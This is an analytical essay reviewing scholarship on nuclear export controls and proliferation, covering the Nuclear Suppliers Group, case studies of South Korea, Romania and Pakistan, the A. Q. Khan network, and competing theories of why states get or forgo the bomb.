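*Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes the diplomacy that followed, using American government records published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Kissinger, then Secretary of State, chose a small, discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters over a large public conference. The group's founding members were Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union.

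France had a strong bargaining position because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join the group without it. French officials worried that other countries would accuse them of joining a cartel of nuclear "haves". They agreed to attend only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, exempt contracts already signed from its decisions and keep its meetings confidential. The National Security Archive says the resulting group worked on a "lowest common denominator" basis.

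The members completed their guidelines in November 1975 and adopted them in January 1976. Buyers had to promise not to use what they bought for nuclear explosions and to protect it against theft or attack. The new trigger list included technology, such as the know-how to run a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. The group revised the rules substantially in 1992.

| Subject | Rules of 1976 | Rules of 1992 |
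|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | On the exported items | On all the buyer's nuclear activities, with exceptions for safety and existing contracts |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | "Restraint" in selling them; supplier's consent needed for enrichment above 20 per cent | Still only "restraint" |
| Dual-use goods | Not covered | A separate list and guidelines |

Gheorghe calls the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) a highly effective cartel from its early years, but Stewart thinks it was incomplete until the 1990s. France would not accept full-scope safeguards as a condition of sale. The Carter administration, which took office in 1977, was more concerned with reprocessing and put its hopes in a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. After a full meeting in September 1977, the group did not meet again until March 1991. According to the NSG's *What are the NSG Guidelines?*, the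 guidelines stayed in place during those years.

The lack of meetings made it harder for suppliers to agree on common controls. By 1976 British officials knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters. These electrical devices have many industrial uses, and some can power enrichment centrifuges. With no working suppliers' group, Britain had to ask other manufacturing countries for controls one by one. Stewart describes the controls that resulted as slow, ad hoc and uneven. Pakistan and South Africa were the two states that built the bomb between 1975 and 1990.

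The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 brought the members back together, and France's decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty removed the main obstacle to full-scope safeguards. Gheorghe writes that the members also agreed to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, but Stewart finds that they could agree only on restraint. In practice the result was close to a ban, since the few such sales after 1991 went to states that already had the technology.

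This history fits only part of the theory. The two superpowers did cooperate, as Gheorghe expects when their rivalry is mild, but France, which was not one of her market regulators, delayed full-scope safeguards for about fifteen years. The superpowers also kept cooperating through the worst years of the later Cold War, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. She quotes the nuclear trade expert Mark Hibbs's observation that East–West strife never threatened the group's effectiveness. That is good evidence of cooperation, but it also suggests that cooperation depends less on how intense the rivalry is than her theory claims. This can't be seen in her data because she treats all of 1975–90 as a period of mild rivalry.

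### South Korea's reprocessing plant

In the 1960s, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France and the United States all offered South Korea nuclear power plants. The British reactors ran on natural uranium, so they would have made the country less dependent on American fuel and given it more freedom to pursue a bomb. The United States won the contract with the help of its Export-Import Bank and political pressure. A buyer that depends on one of the sellers for its defence may not end up with the most useful of several offers.

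South Korea began seeking the option to build nuclear weapons in 1969, when President Nixon's plans to reduce American forces abroad raised doubts about whether the United States would protect it. It asked Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. American intelligence analysts estimated that it could obtain a nuclear weapon within ten years.

The American government first suggested a multinational reprocessing centre as an alternative to the French plant. When South Korea saw this as a chance to play suppliers off against each other, the Americans turned to the suppliers instead. France agreed to withdraw its offer if compensated. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal. The United States warned South Korea that it would stop financing the reactors it had already sold and end all nuclear trade. By January 1976 the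 South Korean government was showing signs of backing down.

Gheorghe presents the blocked sale as a success for the cartel. The suppliers did act together, and it helped that the Americans had only a few governments to persuade. But they applied most of the pressure in 1975, before the group had adopted its guidelines. Kissinger had also promised France that the new rules would not affect its existing contracts, and the National Security Archive notes that the members left such sensitive deals to bilateral talks. The United States stopped the sale by compensating the seller and threatening the buyer, which it might have been able to do without a cartel.

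The effect of a supplier's refusal depended heavily on the buyer. France was going to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant too but, according to Stewart, told Pakistan in March 1977 that it was cancelling the deal. Pakistan turned to uranium enrichment and built the bomb, while South Korea gave up. France had withdrawn the same kind of plant from both countries within about two years, so its refusal alone cannot explain why only South Korea stopped. South Korea relied heavily on the United States for its security and its civilian reactors, which made American threats hard to ignore.

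Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, studied American efforts in both countries and in Iran, and over a West German sale to Brazil. He found that these efforts had mixed results. The United States did not always put non-proliferation ahead of its other interests, and buyers' decisions tended to depend more on underlying conditions than on American diplomacy.

South Korea gave up its pursuit of the bomb gradually. Its scientists experimented with uranium enrichment in an unsafeguarded laboratory that the country had built with American assistance, but soon realised that the laboratory could not produce enough material for a bomb. By 1981 President Chun Doo-hwan had ended the effort and turned to peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

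### Romania's purchases

Romania was a Soviet ally, but it sought much of its nuclear technology in the West. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor in the 1950s but was reluctant to provide power reactors. Romania then played Britain off against France, and in 1966 it agreed to buy a British research reactor. By 1967 it was planning to acquire power plants, a reprocessing facility, and breeder reactors, which produce more fissile material than they consume. That year its prime minister told Soviet leaders that Romania would probably build nuclear weapons if it could.

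In December 1967 the Soviet Union offered Romania a power reactor on condition that Romania return the spent fuel, which contains plutonium. Romania could look for better terms because Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United States and West Germany were all interested in selling it power plants. Canada's offer was so generous that the head of its nuclear company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Canada won, and in 1976 it signed an agreement for five CANDU reactors, which produce more plutonium than the light-water reactors sold by most of its rivals.

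Romania also wanted hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium from spent fuel. It negotiated with the United States while sounding out Britain, France, Sweden and West Germany. In 1978 it chose a French firm, which offered a much lower price and less intrusive inspections than its American competitor. France belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had adopted its guidelines two years earlier. A hot cell laboratory is far from a full reprocessing plant, but members of this cartel were still competing on the strictness of inspections, as Gheorghe's theory says sellers do in a free market.

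After that purchase Romania bought no more nuclear technology from the West. Gheorghe explains that its leaders feared full-scope safeguards, which would have opened all their facilities to inspectors. In 1985 Romanian scientists used the hot cells to extract plutonium, a small step towards becoming a hedger. Four years later a revolution overthrew the country's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, and Romania soon decided to develop only a civilian programme.

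Gheorghe credits the stronger cartel of the 1990s with this change of course. By then Romania could not get fresh fuel for its research reactors, the Canadian power reactors were unfinished, and it could not expand its hot cells into an industrial plant without foreign help. These problems limited the new government's options. But the leader who had wanted the option was dead, and his successors might have abandoned it even if suppliers had been willing. Some sources of supply had also disappeared for commercial reasons. *Nucleonics Week*, a trade newsletter, reported in 1996 that more than 80 per cent of those due to contribute to Romania's programme had left the nuclear business.

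### What else changed after 1974?

Early (2020), reviewing Gheorghe's article in *Article Review 136*, thinks the growing strength of the non-proliferation regime explains the same trends more easily than the number of great powers does. The Zangger Committee, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and regional nuclear-weapon-free zones followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, and in 2004 the United Nations Security Council required all countries to control sensitive exports. Any of these measures might have discouraged some states from seeking the bomb or made it harder for them to get the technology.

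Gheorghe can answer part of this objection. The superpowers sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty and organised the suppliers' group, so they may have used these institutions to regulate the market, in which case the institutions are not a separate cause. In his introduction to *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), a discussion of new historical work on the regime, Gavin writes that the superpowers colluded because each wanted to keep the bomb from friends and enemies alike. But he adds that they also threatened sanctions and promised nuclear protection, which can make states want the bomb less.

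Early's other explanation is that exporters did not know in the 1950s which technologies were safe to share, and learned from India's test that they had been too generous. On this view, they will never again sell enrichment and reprocessing plants as freely as they once did, however many great powers there are.

The timing favours learning as the explanation. Relations between the superpowers had begun to improve by the late 1960s, but they did not organise the suppliers' group until India's test had shocked them. A month after the test, Kissinger admitted to the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards on exports to India had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive. Learning would also affect how to interpret the count of new nuclear states. If exporters formed the group because India had become the seventh nuclear state, the period before the group was bound to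 end with a new nuclear state. Starting the second period one year earlier would move India into it and change the Cold War totals from seven and two to six and three.

Sales may also have fallen because fewer governments wanted to buy. By 2014 Saudi Arabia was the only state still trying to become a hedger, which Gheorghe attributes to the tighter market. But governments could have lost interest for other reasons, such as a change of regime, as in Romania, or confidence in an ally's protection. Orders for nuclear power plants also declined in many countries after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, so fewer governments had a civilian reason to want enrichment or reprocessing. Gheorghe's data cover completed sales, so they cannot distinguish a buyer whom every supplier refused from one who never asked. A record of refused requests would provide a better test.

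The data may also make the market look more closed than it was, because they cover only complete facilities and Pakistan bought much of its enrichment programme as components. Pakistan later passed enrichment technology to North Korea and Iran, partly through the engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. Gheorghe sees these two cases as evidence of the cartel's strength, since both buyers had to go to a supplier outside it. But a single outside supplier could still be enough to spread the technology. North Korea, however, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 2006, in a reactor it had built itself.

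Gheorghe's *Market of Doom* extends the argument to more countries. She counts more than thirty states that have sought the bomb, of which ten succeeded. She argues that China, India and Israel took advantage of commercial rivalry in the early Cold War, whereas Brazil and Iraq came later, when suppliers were acting together. The extra cases make it less likely that the three in her article were unusual. But the comparison still does not separate the effect of competition from that of time, because the successes all began early and the failures came late. Studying states that failed in the 1960s despite having several willing suppliers, or that succeeded later without any, would help separate the two.

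The explanations do lead to different predictions. Gheorghe believes that American predominance began to end around 2014, and predicts that as great powers become more numerous and their rivalry intensifies, controls will weaken and the number of nuclear states will rise sharply. If exporters have learned their lesson, or if treaties and norms are keeping the number down, there is no reason to expect such a rise. Early suggested in 2020 that sharp increases in both nuclear proliferation and sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology over the next ten to twenty years would settle the question in Gheorghe's favour.

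## Does it matter more who the suppliers are than how many there are?

In Gheorghe's theory, exporters mainly want market share, so each additional seller helps the buyer. Other political scientists start from the supplier's own security. A state that fears its neighbour may help that neighbour's enemy get the bomb for little or no money, but may refuse at any price to help a state whose bomb it expects to suffer from. If so, we could better predict where nuclear weapons will spread by knowing the suppliers' enemies than by counting the suppliers.

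### Helping an enemy's enemy

Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, studied "sensitive" nuclear assistance, meaning transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. He starts from the idea that a new nuclear state harms some states more than others. States that could otherwise use force against it lose the most, because they can no longer do so safely. States that could never have attacked it lose little, and may gain if its weapons restrain a common enemy.

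From this he derives three conditions:

- A state is less likely to help if it can project military power over the recipient.
- It is more likely to help if the two share an enemy.
- It is less likely to help if a superpower can put pressure on it, since superpowers can project power widely and so tend to oppose new nuclear states.

Kroenig used data from 1951 to 2000 to test which circumstances went together with sensitive assistance. According to IGERT, an American graduate programme that supported his doctoral research, the possible suppliers were nuclear states and others that had mastered parts of the fuel cycle, and the possible recipients were all non-nuclear states. He found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most, and he found no support for explanations that stress economic motives.

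He also examined individual cases, three of which the Carnegie Endowment (2010) summarises. The Soviet Union gave China designs and key parts for reprocessing and enrichment plants between 1958 and 1960, to limit the American role in Asia. France reportedly gave Israel weapon designs and helped it build a reprocessing plant, because Egypt's president was interfering in French Algeria. China gave Pakistan a bomb design, help with enrichment, and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs, because it feared Indian power.

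Competition for market share does not easily explain the Chinese transfer, since no commercial exporter was offering bomb designs or weapons-grade uranium. China wanted Pakistan to have the bomb, whereas the unconcerned seller in the earlier invented example was only indifferent. If a monopolist in that example gained 30 from every unit sold instead of losing 30, it would sell 55 units, more than any number of concerned competitors would sell combined.

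The Soviet case fits Kroenig's theory less well. The Soviet Union bordered China and could threaten it with force, so Kroenig's first condition predicts a refusal, while his second predicts help. It helped for about two years and then stopped. The theory can explain both decisions afterwards, but it would be more useful if it could predict which condition will outweigh the other.

Other transfers have no obvious strategic motive. Wellerstein, a historian who reviewed Kroenig's book, lists Italy's help to Iraq in the late 1970s among the main examples of nuclear assistance, but Italy had no clear enemy that an Iraqi bomb would have restrained. The later transfers from Pakistan are ambiguous because A. Q. Khan's smuggling network carried them out, and Pakistan's strategic position explains little about them if Khan was acting mainly for himself.

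IGERT reports that economic motives, measured by trade dependence, had only a small influence, but a country's trade figures may not show how much one contract mattered to a reactor company with few orders. Sensitive assistance is also narrower than the category in Gheorghe's data, which includes ordinary reactors. Exporters might compete for reactor contracts but offer bomb technology only to states they want to strengthen.

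*Importing the Bomb*, a companion study by Kroenig, found that sensitive transfers were an important determinant of which states acquired nuclear weapons. Recipients can skip stages of design, learn from experienced scientists, save money and avoid some international pressure. But the states that get this help may also be unusually determined to build a bomb, so the finding could overstate the effect of the help.

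### Civil sales as foreign policy

Most nuclear exports are for civil use. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (Fuhrmann, 2008) argues that governments use these sales as a tool of security policy, selling to allies to keep alliances strong and to their enemies' enemies to build partnerships against a common threat. They avoid selling to their own enemies and are especially willing to sell to enemies of the superpowers.

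Fuhrmann tested these predictions on civil nuclear cooperation agreements and found robust support. A seller that cared only about market share would have less reason to favour allies over other customers who could pay. He also found that concern about proliferation had little effect on who received help. States pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civil technology, and states that had legally renounced them were less likely to.

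Fuhrmann gives the 2005 American agreement with India as an example. The United States agreed to allow sales of fuel and reactor parts to a nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argues that it did so because it saw India as a partner against China's growing power.

His model correctly predicts Canada's cooperation with India from 1955 to 1976, but not Canada's agreement with Romania, West Germany's with Brazil, or France's and Italy's with Iraq. Several Western exporters were bidding against one another in Romania, which favors Gheorghe's account.

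Fuhrmann drew two other possible explanations from ten such cases: that new suppliers behave differently from established ones, and that oil producers are more likely to receive nuclear help. He found no significant support for either when he tested them on the full data. That counts against them as general rules, but oil could still have mattered in the Iraqi deals.

### Do civil programmes lead to weapons?

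Suppliers' reasons for making civil nuclear sales matter more if those sales help states build bombs, and Fuhrmann argues that they do. Civil cooperation trains scientists and creates a nuclear bureaucracy, which makes a weapons programme cheaper and gives it supporters inside the government. He therefore thinks that even providing training or a research reactor adds to the risk that a state will build a bomb.

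He estimated how civil cooperation changes the chance that a state without a weapons programme starts one in a given year, and the chance that a state without the bomb acquires it. Both chances were higher for states with more civil cooperation. But his other finding, that states already pursuing weapons attract more civil help, complicates this one. A government may start signing civil agreements because it is considering a bomb, some years before historians can date the start of its weapons programme.

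Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached a different conclusion by looking only at nuclear power programmes. He compared how often countries with and without power reactors began seeking nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2000, counting each country once per year.

| Country's power reactors | Country-years | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme |
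|---|---|---|
| One or more operating | 592 | 0.17 per cent |
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25 per cent |
| One or more operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51 per cent |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20 per cent |

The result depends on whether one counts reactors under construction. If one does, countries with a power programme look more than twice as likely to seek the bomb, but this is based on only four cases (0.51 per cent of 780). Richer, more industrialised countries are also more likely to have reactors and the means to build weapons. When Miller controlled for this, the odds of seeking the bomb were 40 per cent higher for countries with a power programme, which was not a statistically significant difference. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

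He grants that these tests could miss a moderate effect because they rely on rare events. Among states that sought the bomb after 1954, four of the nine with a nuclear power programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one.

Miller's explanation is that power programmes make a bomb technically easier but politically harder, partly because they attract attention. In sixty declassified assessments, American intelligence underestimated the weapons programmes of countries with power reactors 15 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for other countries. It also overestimated the programmes of countries with reactors much more often than those of other countries, so closer attention made analysts more suspicious but not more accurate. States seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years when they had a power programme and 9 per cent of the years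 when they did not.

Second, nuclear power programmes depend on imports. In 2017 only twelve countries made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type, and eleven of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1977 most of the Taiwanese officials at a meeting on American demands said Taiwan had to accept them. Nuclear plants would soon provide half its electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel.

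Sweden at first designed its energy programme to help it build weapons too. Its early reactors used American heavy water, and making a bomb with them would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. Sweden then found that reactors fuelled with enriched uranium were cheaper, partly because the United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage countries to choose such reactors. The fuel came with American inspections, and the reactors produced plutonium less suited to weapons.

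Here concentrated supply gave a supplier power over its customers, but the supplier still had to be willing to use that power. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions over its weapons programme, which began before American policy hardened in the 1960s. South Africa did face sanctions, but its leaders believed these would continue because of apartheid even if they gave up the bomb.

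Fuhrmann and Miller partly disagree because they measure different things. Fuhrmann's data include more than twenty countries that signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Miller excludes research reactors, although one produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. His results are therefore reassuring about inspected power stations, but they don't show that reactor exports in general are safe.

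### Competition for followers

Great powers also supply nuclear technology to win the loyalty of other states. In *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, Colgan and Miller (2019) treat the Cold War blocs as two hierarchies, each with a superpower above weaker states. They identify three ways one bloc can affect what happens inside the other.

In competitive shaming, one superpower criticises its rival in front of the rival's followers, who may then expect more from their leader. Colgan and Miller argue that Soviet criticism of this kind led the United States to launch Atoms for Peace to keep its followers loyal and attract new ones. In outbidding, a superpower offers more than its rival, as the Soviet Union tried to do with its own assistance programme. The third mechanism is cooperation between the blocs. The superpowers worked together on the International Atomic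 Energy Agency because the spread of nuclear technology could weaken their dominance over other states.

Gheorghe, by contrast, traces Atoms for Peace to the other exporters whose trade the United States could not stop. On that view, the United States would probably have started exporting even without Soviet criticism. Colgan and Miller's account implies that competition between two superpowers could increase the help on offer even if no other country had anything to sell. The United States faced pressure from both the Soviet Union and other exporters in 1953, so the programme's timing does not show which led to it. American records of what officials feared most would be better evidence. Colgan and Miller themselves present their historical evidence as a check on whether their argument is plausible.

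### When superpowers keep others out

Coe and Vaynman use a model to explain how the same two rivals could later cooperate against the spread of weapons. Some scholars see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain that most states wanted, and others see it as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. The model combines both views. As Julia Macdonald explains in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), most states would rather few countries had the bomb than many, so they give it up voluntarily. A few want it regardless, and the superpowers have to stop them.

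The superpowers must enforce nonproliferation together. Enforcement is expensive, so they need to share the cost, and each has to keep the other from exploiting it. If the United States forced its allies to give up the bomb while the Soviet Union let its own allies build it, the United States would have spent resources weakening its own side.

An invented example shows why the number of determined states matters. Suppose that preventing further spread is worth 60 to each superpower, and that stopping one determined state costs 10. If two superpowers split the cost, each pays 5 per state and gains as long as there are fewer than twelve states to stop. A superpower acting alone gains only if there are fewer than six.

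The number of determined states can also change. A government that has given up the bomb may reconsider if it no longer expects the superpowers to stop its rivals from getting one. If the number rose from eight to fourteen, the cost to each superpower would rise from 40 to 70, and neither would have reason to continue. The arrangement therefore lasts only while both superpowers want to prevent the spread, each trusts the other to restrain its own allies, and most other states comply without being forced.

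Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers became interested in colluding because allies with nuclear weapons had disrupted their alliances. They document how the superpowers cooperated to negotiate and enforce the treaty, and find support for their predictions in data on how the two reacted when states failed to join or comply with it. Leopoldo Nuti, another contributor to the forum, doubts that trouble with France and China was the main reason for the change. He thinks the Soviet Union worried most about West Germany, and that both superpowers wanted a more stable relationship once each could destroy the other. If he is right, the superpowers colluded partly because of the balance between them, and rivals with a different balance might not.

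Macdonald points out that the model covers two superpowers and leaves open what happens when there is only one, or when another power rises. A single superpower has no one to share costs with, yet Gheorghe expects a single great power to regulate the market best. The slow spread of nuclear weapons after 1991 fits her prediction but doesn't refute the logic of cost-sharing, since one power can still enforce nonproliferation alone if few states need stopping. The present may be a harder test. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that growing competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that supported the treaty system.

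### Three exporters in the 1970s

Smaller suppliers responded to American pressure in different ways. *Inter-Continental Rebellion*, a preprint dated 31 August 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, compares French, Canadian and West German nuclear exports to Asia between 1968 and 1978. It attributes their behaviour to "nuclear consciousness", a supplier's understanding of what it may properly sell, given its nuclear history and abilities. France maintained its attitude despite the pressure, Canada moved decisively towards restraint after India's nuclear test, and West Germany's position was comparatively fragile.

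The comparison is useful because all three countries exported in the same market, so the number of suppliers cannot explain why they behaved differently. A government's "consciousness" is harder to test, because a researcher who judges it partly from what the government exported cannot then use it to explain those exports. Attitudes also don't determine outcomes by themselves. France kept its independent outlook but withdrew its reprocessing plants from South Korea and Pakistan. Canada became stricter in Asia but agreed to sell reactors to Romania in the later 1970s.

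### Comparing the explanations case by case

| Transfer | Competition among sellers | Supplier's political motive |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union to China, 1958–60 | Weak explanation, since an ally provided the help | Strong at first, because both opposed the United States |
| France to Israel, 1959–65 | Gheorghe thinks Israel benefited from commercial rivalry | Strong, because both opposed Egypt |
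| Canada to India, 1955–76 | Plausible, since India had several possible suppliers | Fuhrmann's model predicts the cooperation |
| Canada to Romania, 1970s | Strong, since Canada had several rivals for the contract | Fuhrmann's model does not predict the agreement |
| Italy to Iraq, 1970s | Possible, though oil may have mattered more | Weak, since they had no obvious common enemy |
| China to Pakistan, 1980s | Weak, since commercial exporters did not sell bomb designs | Strong, because both feared India |

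If only the number of suppliers mattered, any new seller would make the technology easier to get. In Kroenig's theory, the effect depends on who the new seller's enemies are and whether it could use force against the buyer. China's transfer to Pakistan is the clearest evidence for Kroenig here, because one willing supplier provided what commercial competition had not. The Romanian case supports Gheorghe, because exporters improved their offers to Romania even though Kroenig's theory implies they would not help it.

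The two approaches also differ in how well they explain change over time. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after 1975, although India and Pakistan were still enemies, as were Israel and its neighbours. Coordination among suppliers explains a fall across the whole market more easily than shared enemies do. But a market-wide explanation doesn't easily explain differences between buyers in the same years, such as why Pakistan could get a bomb design from China when other states could not. The suppliers' motives therefore seem to matter most for the rare transfers that bring a state closest to a weapon, while competition has more influence on the terms of ordinary civil sales.

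Complete records of bids and refusals would allow a better test of whether competition or suppliers' motives matter more. If competition matters more, the same exporter should offer looser conditions when a buyer has more alternatives, even if their political relations stay the same. If motives matter more, the exporter's offers should change with its allies and enemies, even if the number of competitors does not.

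## What can a state do when every supplier refuses?

After France cancelled Pakistan's reprocessing plant, Pakistan built the bomb by enriching uranium instead. Other states that suppliers turned away have smuggled equipment, traded technology with one another or made what they needed at home. Refusal may still prevent a state from ever getting the capability, delay its programme or make the programme easier to detect. A government that smuggles parts has to deal with manufacturers, shippers and middlemen who can reveal the programme. The nuclear record contains more evidence of delay and detection than of prevention.

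### Making centrifuges at home

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the lighter uranium-235 from uranium-238. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s design without foreign help or any materials that export controls could withhold. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. He told MIT News that the research also included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

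Two sources count the countries that managed with little or no help, but they use different criteria. Nextgov's *Expert*, a press account of the article, reports that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", a level that Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could now reach. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of twenty states built enrichment facilities without outside help, and that several of the others could have done so. A country with a small team and some foreign advice might belong in the first count but not the second.

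In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that home-grown programmes took two years on average to develop simpler centrifuges, whereas Pakistan took six to complete the more complicated design it eventually used. These figures cover only the centrifuge itself, and a state that wants a bomb also needs a plant full of centrifuges and a working weapon.

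Kemp argues that the technology needed for a bomb has not advanced, while most countries' industries have. When the United States designed its export policy in the 1950s, the necessary tools were the most advanced of their time. He told MIT News that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, and that there is now "really no way" to stop countries from producing centrifuges suitable for making weapons. He concludes that governments should focus more on why states want the bomb, especially the threats they face and the status they hope to gain.

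Nextgov reports that he still considers export controls useful against higher-performance centrifuges and against routes to the bomb that don't use centrifuges. The controls also slow a state down by forcing it to solve problems that a supplier would have solved for it.

The history of twenty countries may make home production look easier than it would be for most others, because it covers countries that started a programme, and governments are more likely to start one if they already have capable engineers. Italy and Sweden, two of those that developed centrifuges independently, had far more industry to draw on than Libya did. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on smuggling and export controls, finds, however, that the states that have caused most concern, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on illicit or questionable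 purchases abroad.

But smuggling does not prove that a state had no alternative. A government may smuggle to save time, even if its own engineers could eventually do the job. What happens after the smuggling stops is therefore more informative than the smuggling itself.

### Suppliers outside the cartel

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* recounts how he copied its blueprints, returned to Pakistan, and used them and his European contacts to build the enrichment plant that produced the material for the country's first bomb. Iraq's secret centrifuge programme, started in 1987, made little progress until several disaffected German engineers helped it build a modified version of an old Urenco machine.

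Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, so a buyer that suppliers had refused became a supplier itself. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004), written shortly after investigators exposed the network, distinguishes two kinds of illicit supply. In "first-tier" proliferation, a state obtains technology from companies or state programmes in countries that belong to the nuclear exporters' groups. In "second-tier" proliferation, developing countries outside those groups supply one another. A proliferation ring forms when several such countries trade what each does best.

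The main example is an apparent barter between Pakistan and North Korea. According to unnamed Pakistani, South Korean and American officials, North Korea provided plans for its Nodong missile from as early as 1993. Pakistan tested its own version in April 1998. That year A. Q. Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending North Korea centrifuge blueprints and components. Pakistan was short of hard currency, and North Korea wanted enriched uranium because a 1994 agreement with the United States had frozen its plutonium production. The two countries could exchange the technology each wanted without a Western supplier.

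Braun and Chyba warned that rings of this kind, unless governments checked them, would ultimately make export controls moot. Their members would build up their own industries, need the established exporters less and less, and get weapons sooner and more cheaply. But supply within the ring was highly concentrated, with the trade in enrichment technology centred on Pakistan and the missile trade on North Korea. Closing one network therefore removed the main source of centrifuges for every customer at once. This would have been much harder if five or six countries had been selling them.

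Gheorghe sees Iran and North Korea's having to go to Pakistan as a sign of the cartel's strength. If Kemp is right, they didn't need a supplier at all. Both states kept working on centrifuges after Khan's network closed. Montgomery reports that North Korea was probably making its own by 2009, the year Iran first managed to test a machine based on a new design. Losing their supplier had not stopped either state by then, as Kemp would expect, but both had started from Khan's designs, so neither case shows that they would have got as far without him.

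North Korea's plutonium programme is better evidence for Kemp's general point, though it did not involve centrifuges. Braun and Chyba describe its reactors as probably modelled on a British type of the 1950s and built from information in the technical literature. Because North Korea did not have to buy a reactor of this type, no supplier could block the programme by refusing to sell one. But unnamed American officials said that when North Korea prepared to restart reprocessing in 2003, it had bought a chemical for the purpose from a Chinese company.

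Gheorghe is right that exporters had closed the legal market for enrichment plants to these two states. That shows how widely the cartel's rules applied, but not how much they affected states willing to do without the legal market.

### Ability without weapons

Far fewer states have the bomb than seem able to build centrifuges. Kemp identified more than a dozen countries that developed the technology independently, and he told MIT News that most had stopped at the ability to make weapons and seemed satisfied with it. Many of them value their economic and security ties with the United States more than a bomb, particularly if nobody is threatening them. They have also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many see giving up the bomb as part of being a responsible state.

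This answer makes his argument less alarming than it first appears. Technical ability has spread far more widely than nuclear weapons, so its further spread need not produce many more nuclear states. The answer also suggests that export controls do not explain the restraint of countries that could already make the material.

Predictions based on technology alone have been inaccurate. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans recalls that in 1976 the strategist Thomas Schelling expected even comparatively non-industrial countries to have little difficulty building a bomb within ten or fifteen years. More recently, two veterans of the American nuclear programme wrote that any well-industrialised society with the money and determination could build one in less than three years. Hymans compared such claims with what happened in the 17 states that, by his count, launched a dedicated weapons project.

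| Project began | Projects | Successes by 2012 | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–69 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| 1970–2010 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Luck is unlikely to explain the difference in success rates. If a project's starting date made no difference, the chance that all seven early projects would be among the ten successes is

C(10, 7) / C(17, 7) = 120 / 19,448,

or about 0.6 per cent. Leaving out Iran, whose project Hymans treats as undecided, raises it only to about 1 per cent. The figure flatters the pattern somewhat if one picks 1970 as the dividing line after seeing the results. The average of 17 years is less secure, because it combines three very different cases. South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29, counting from 1980 to its test in 2009, since Hymans considers the 2006 test a failure.

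### Badly managed programmes

Hymans thinks the main reason for the decline is bad management. A bomb project needs large numbers of scientists and technicians to do careful work for years. In his view, they do it best when leaders give them ample resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Leaders are more likely to interfere under what he calls "neo-patrimonial" rule, where institutions are weak and power is personal. Since 1970 most would-be nuclear states have been developing countries, where this kind of rule is more common.

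China and Yugoslavia are two of Hymans's main cases. In China, General Nie Rongzhen protected the scientists from much of the political interference of Mao's time, and the country tested a bomb in 1964. In Yugoslavia, Tito ordered work on a bomb after India's test in 1974 but never got one. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), reviewing Hymans's book, agreed that cases like these illustrate the importance of good management, but noted that he was trying to establish a far more ambitious general theory of how efficiently states build the bomb.

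Reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) accept that mismanagement matters but question how much it explains. Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union was the kind of state that should have failed, yet it ran the second-fastest project in history. Gaurav Kampani makes a similar objection about Iraq, where Saddam Hussein largely left his nuclear scientists alone between 1981 and 1987 and they still achieved little. Iraq also succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons under Saddam, so a general inability to manage scientists can't be the whole explanation.

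Hymans replies in the same roundtable that institutions create tendencies rather than fixed outcomes, and that an exceptional manager such as Nie can overcome those tendencies. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a historian who looks for a good manager after a project has succeeded will probably find one.

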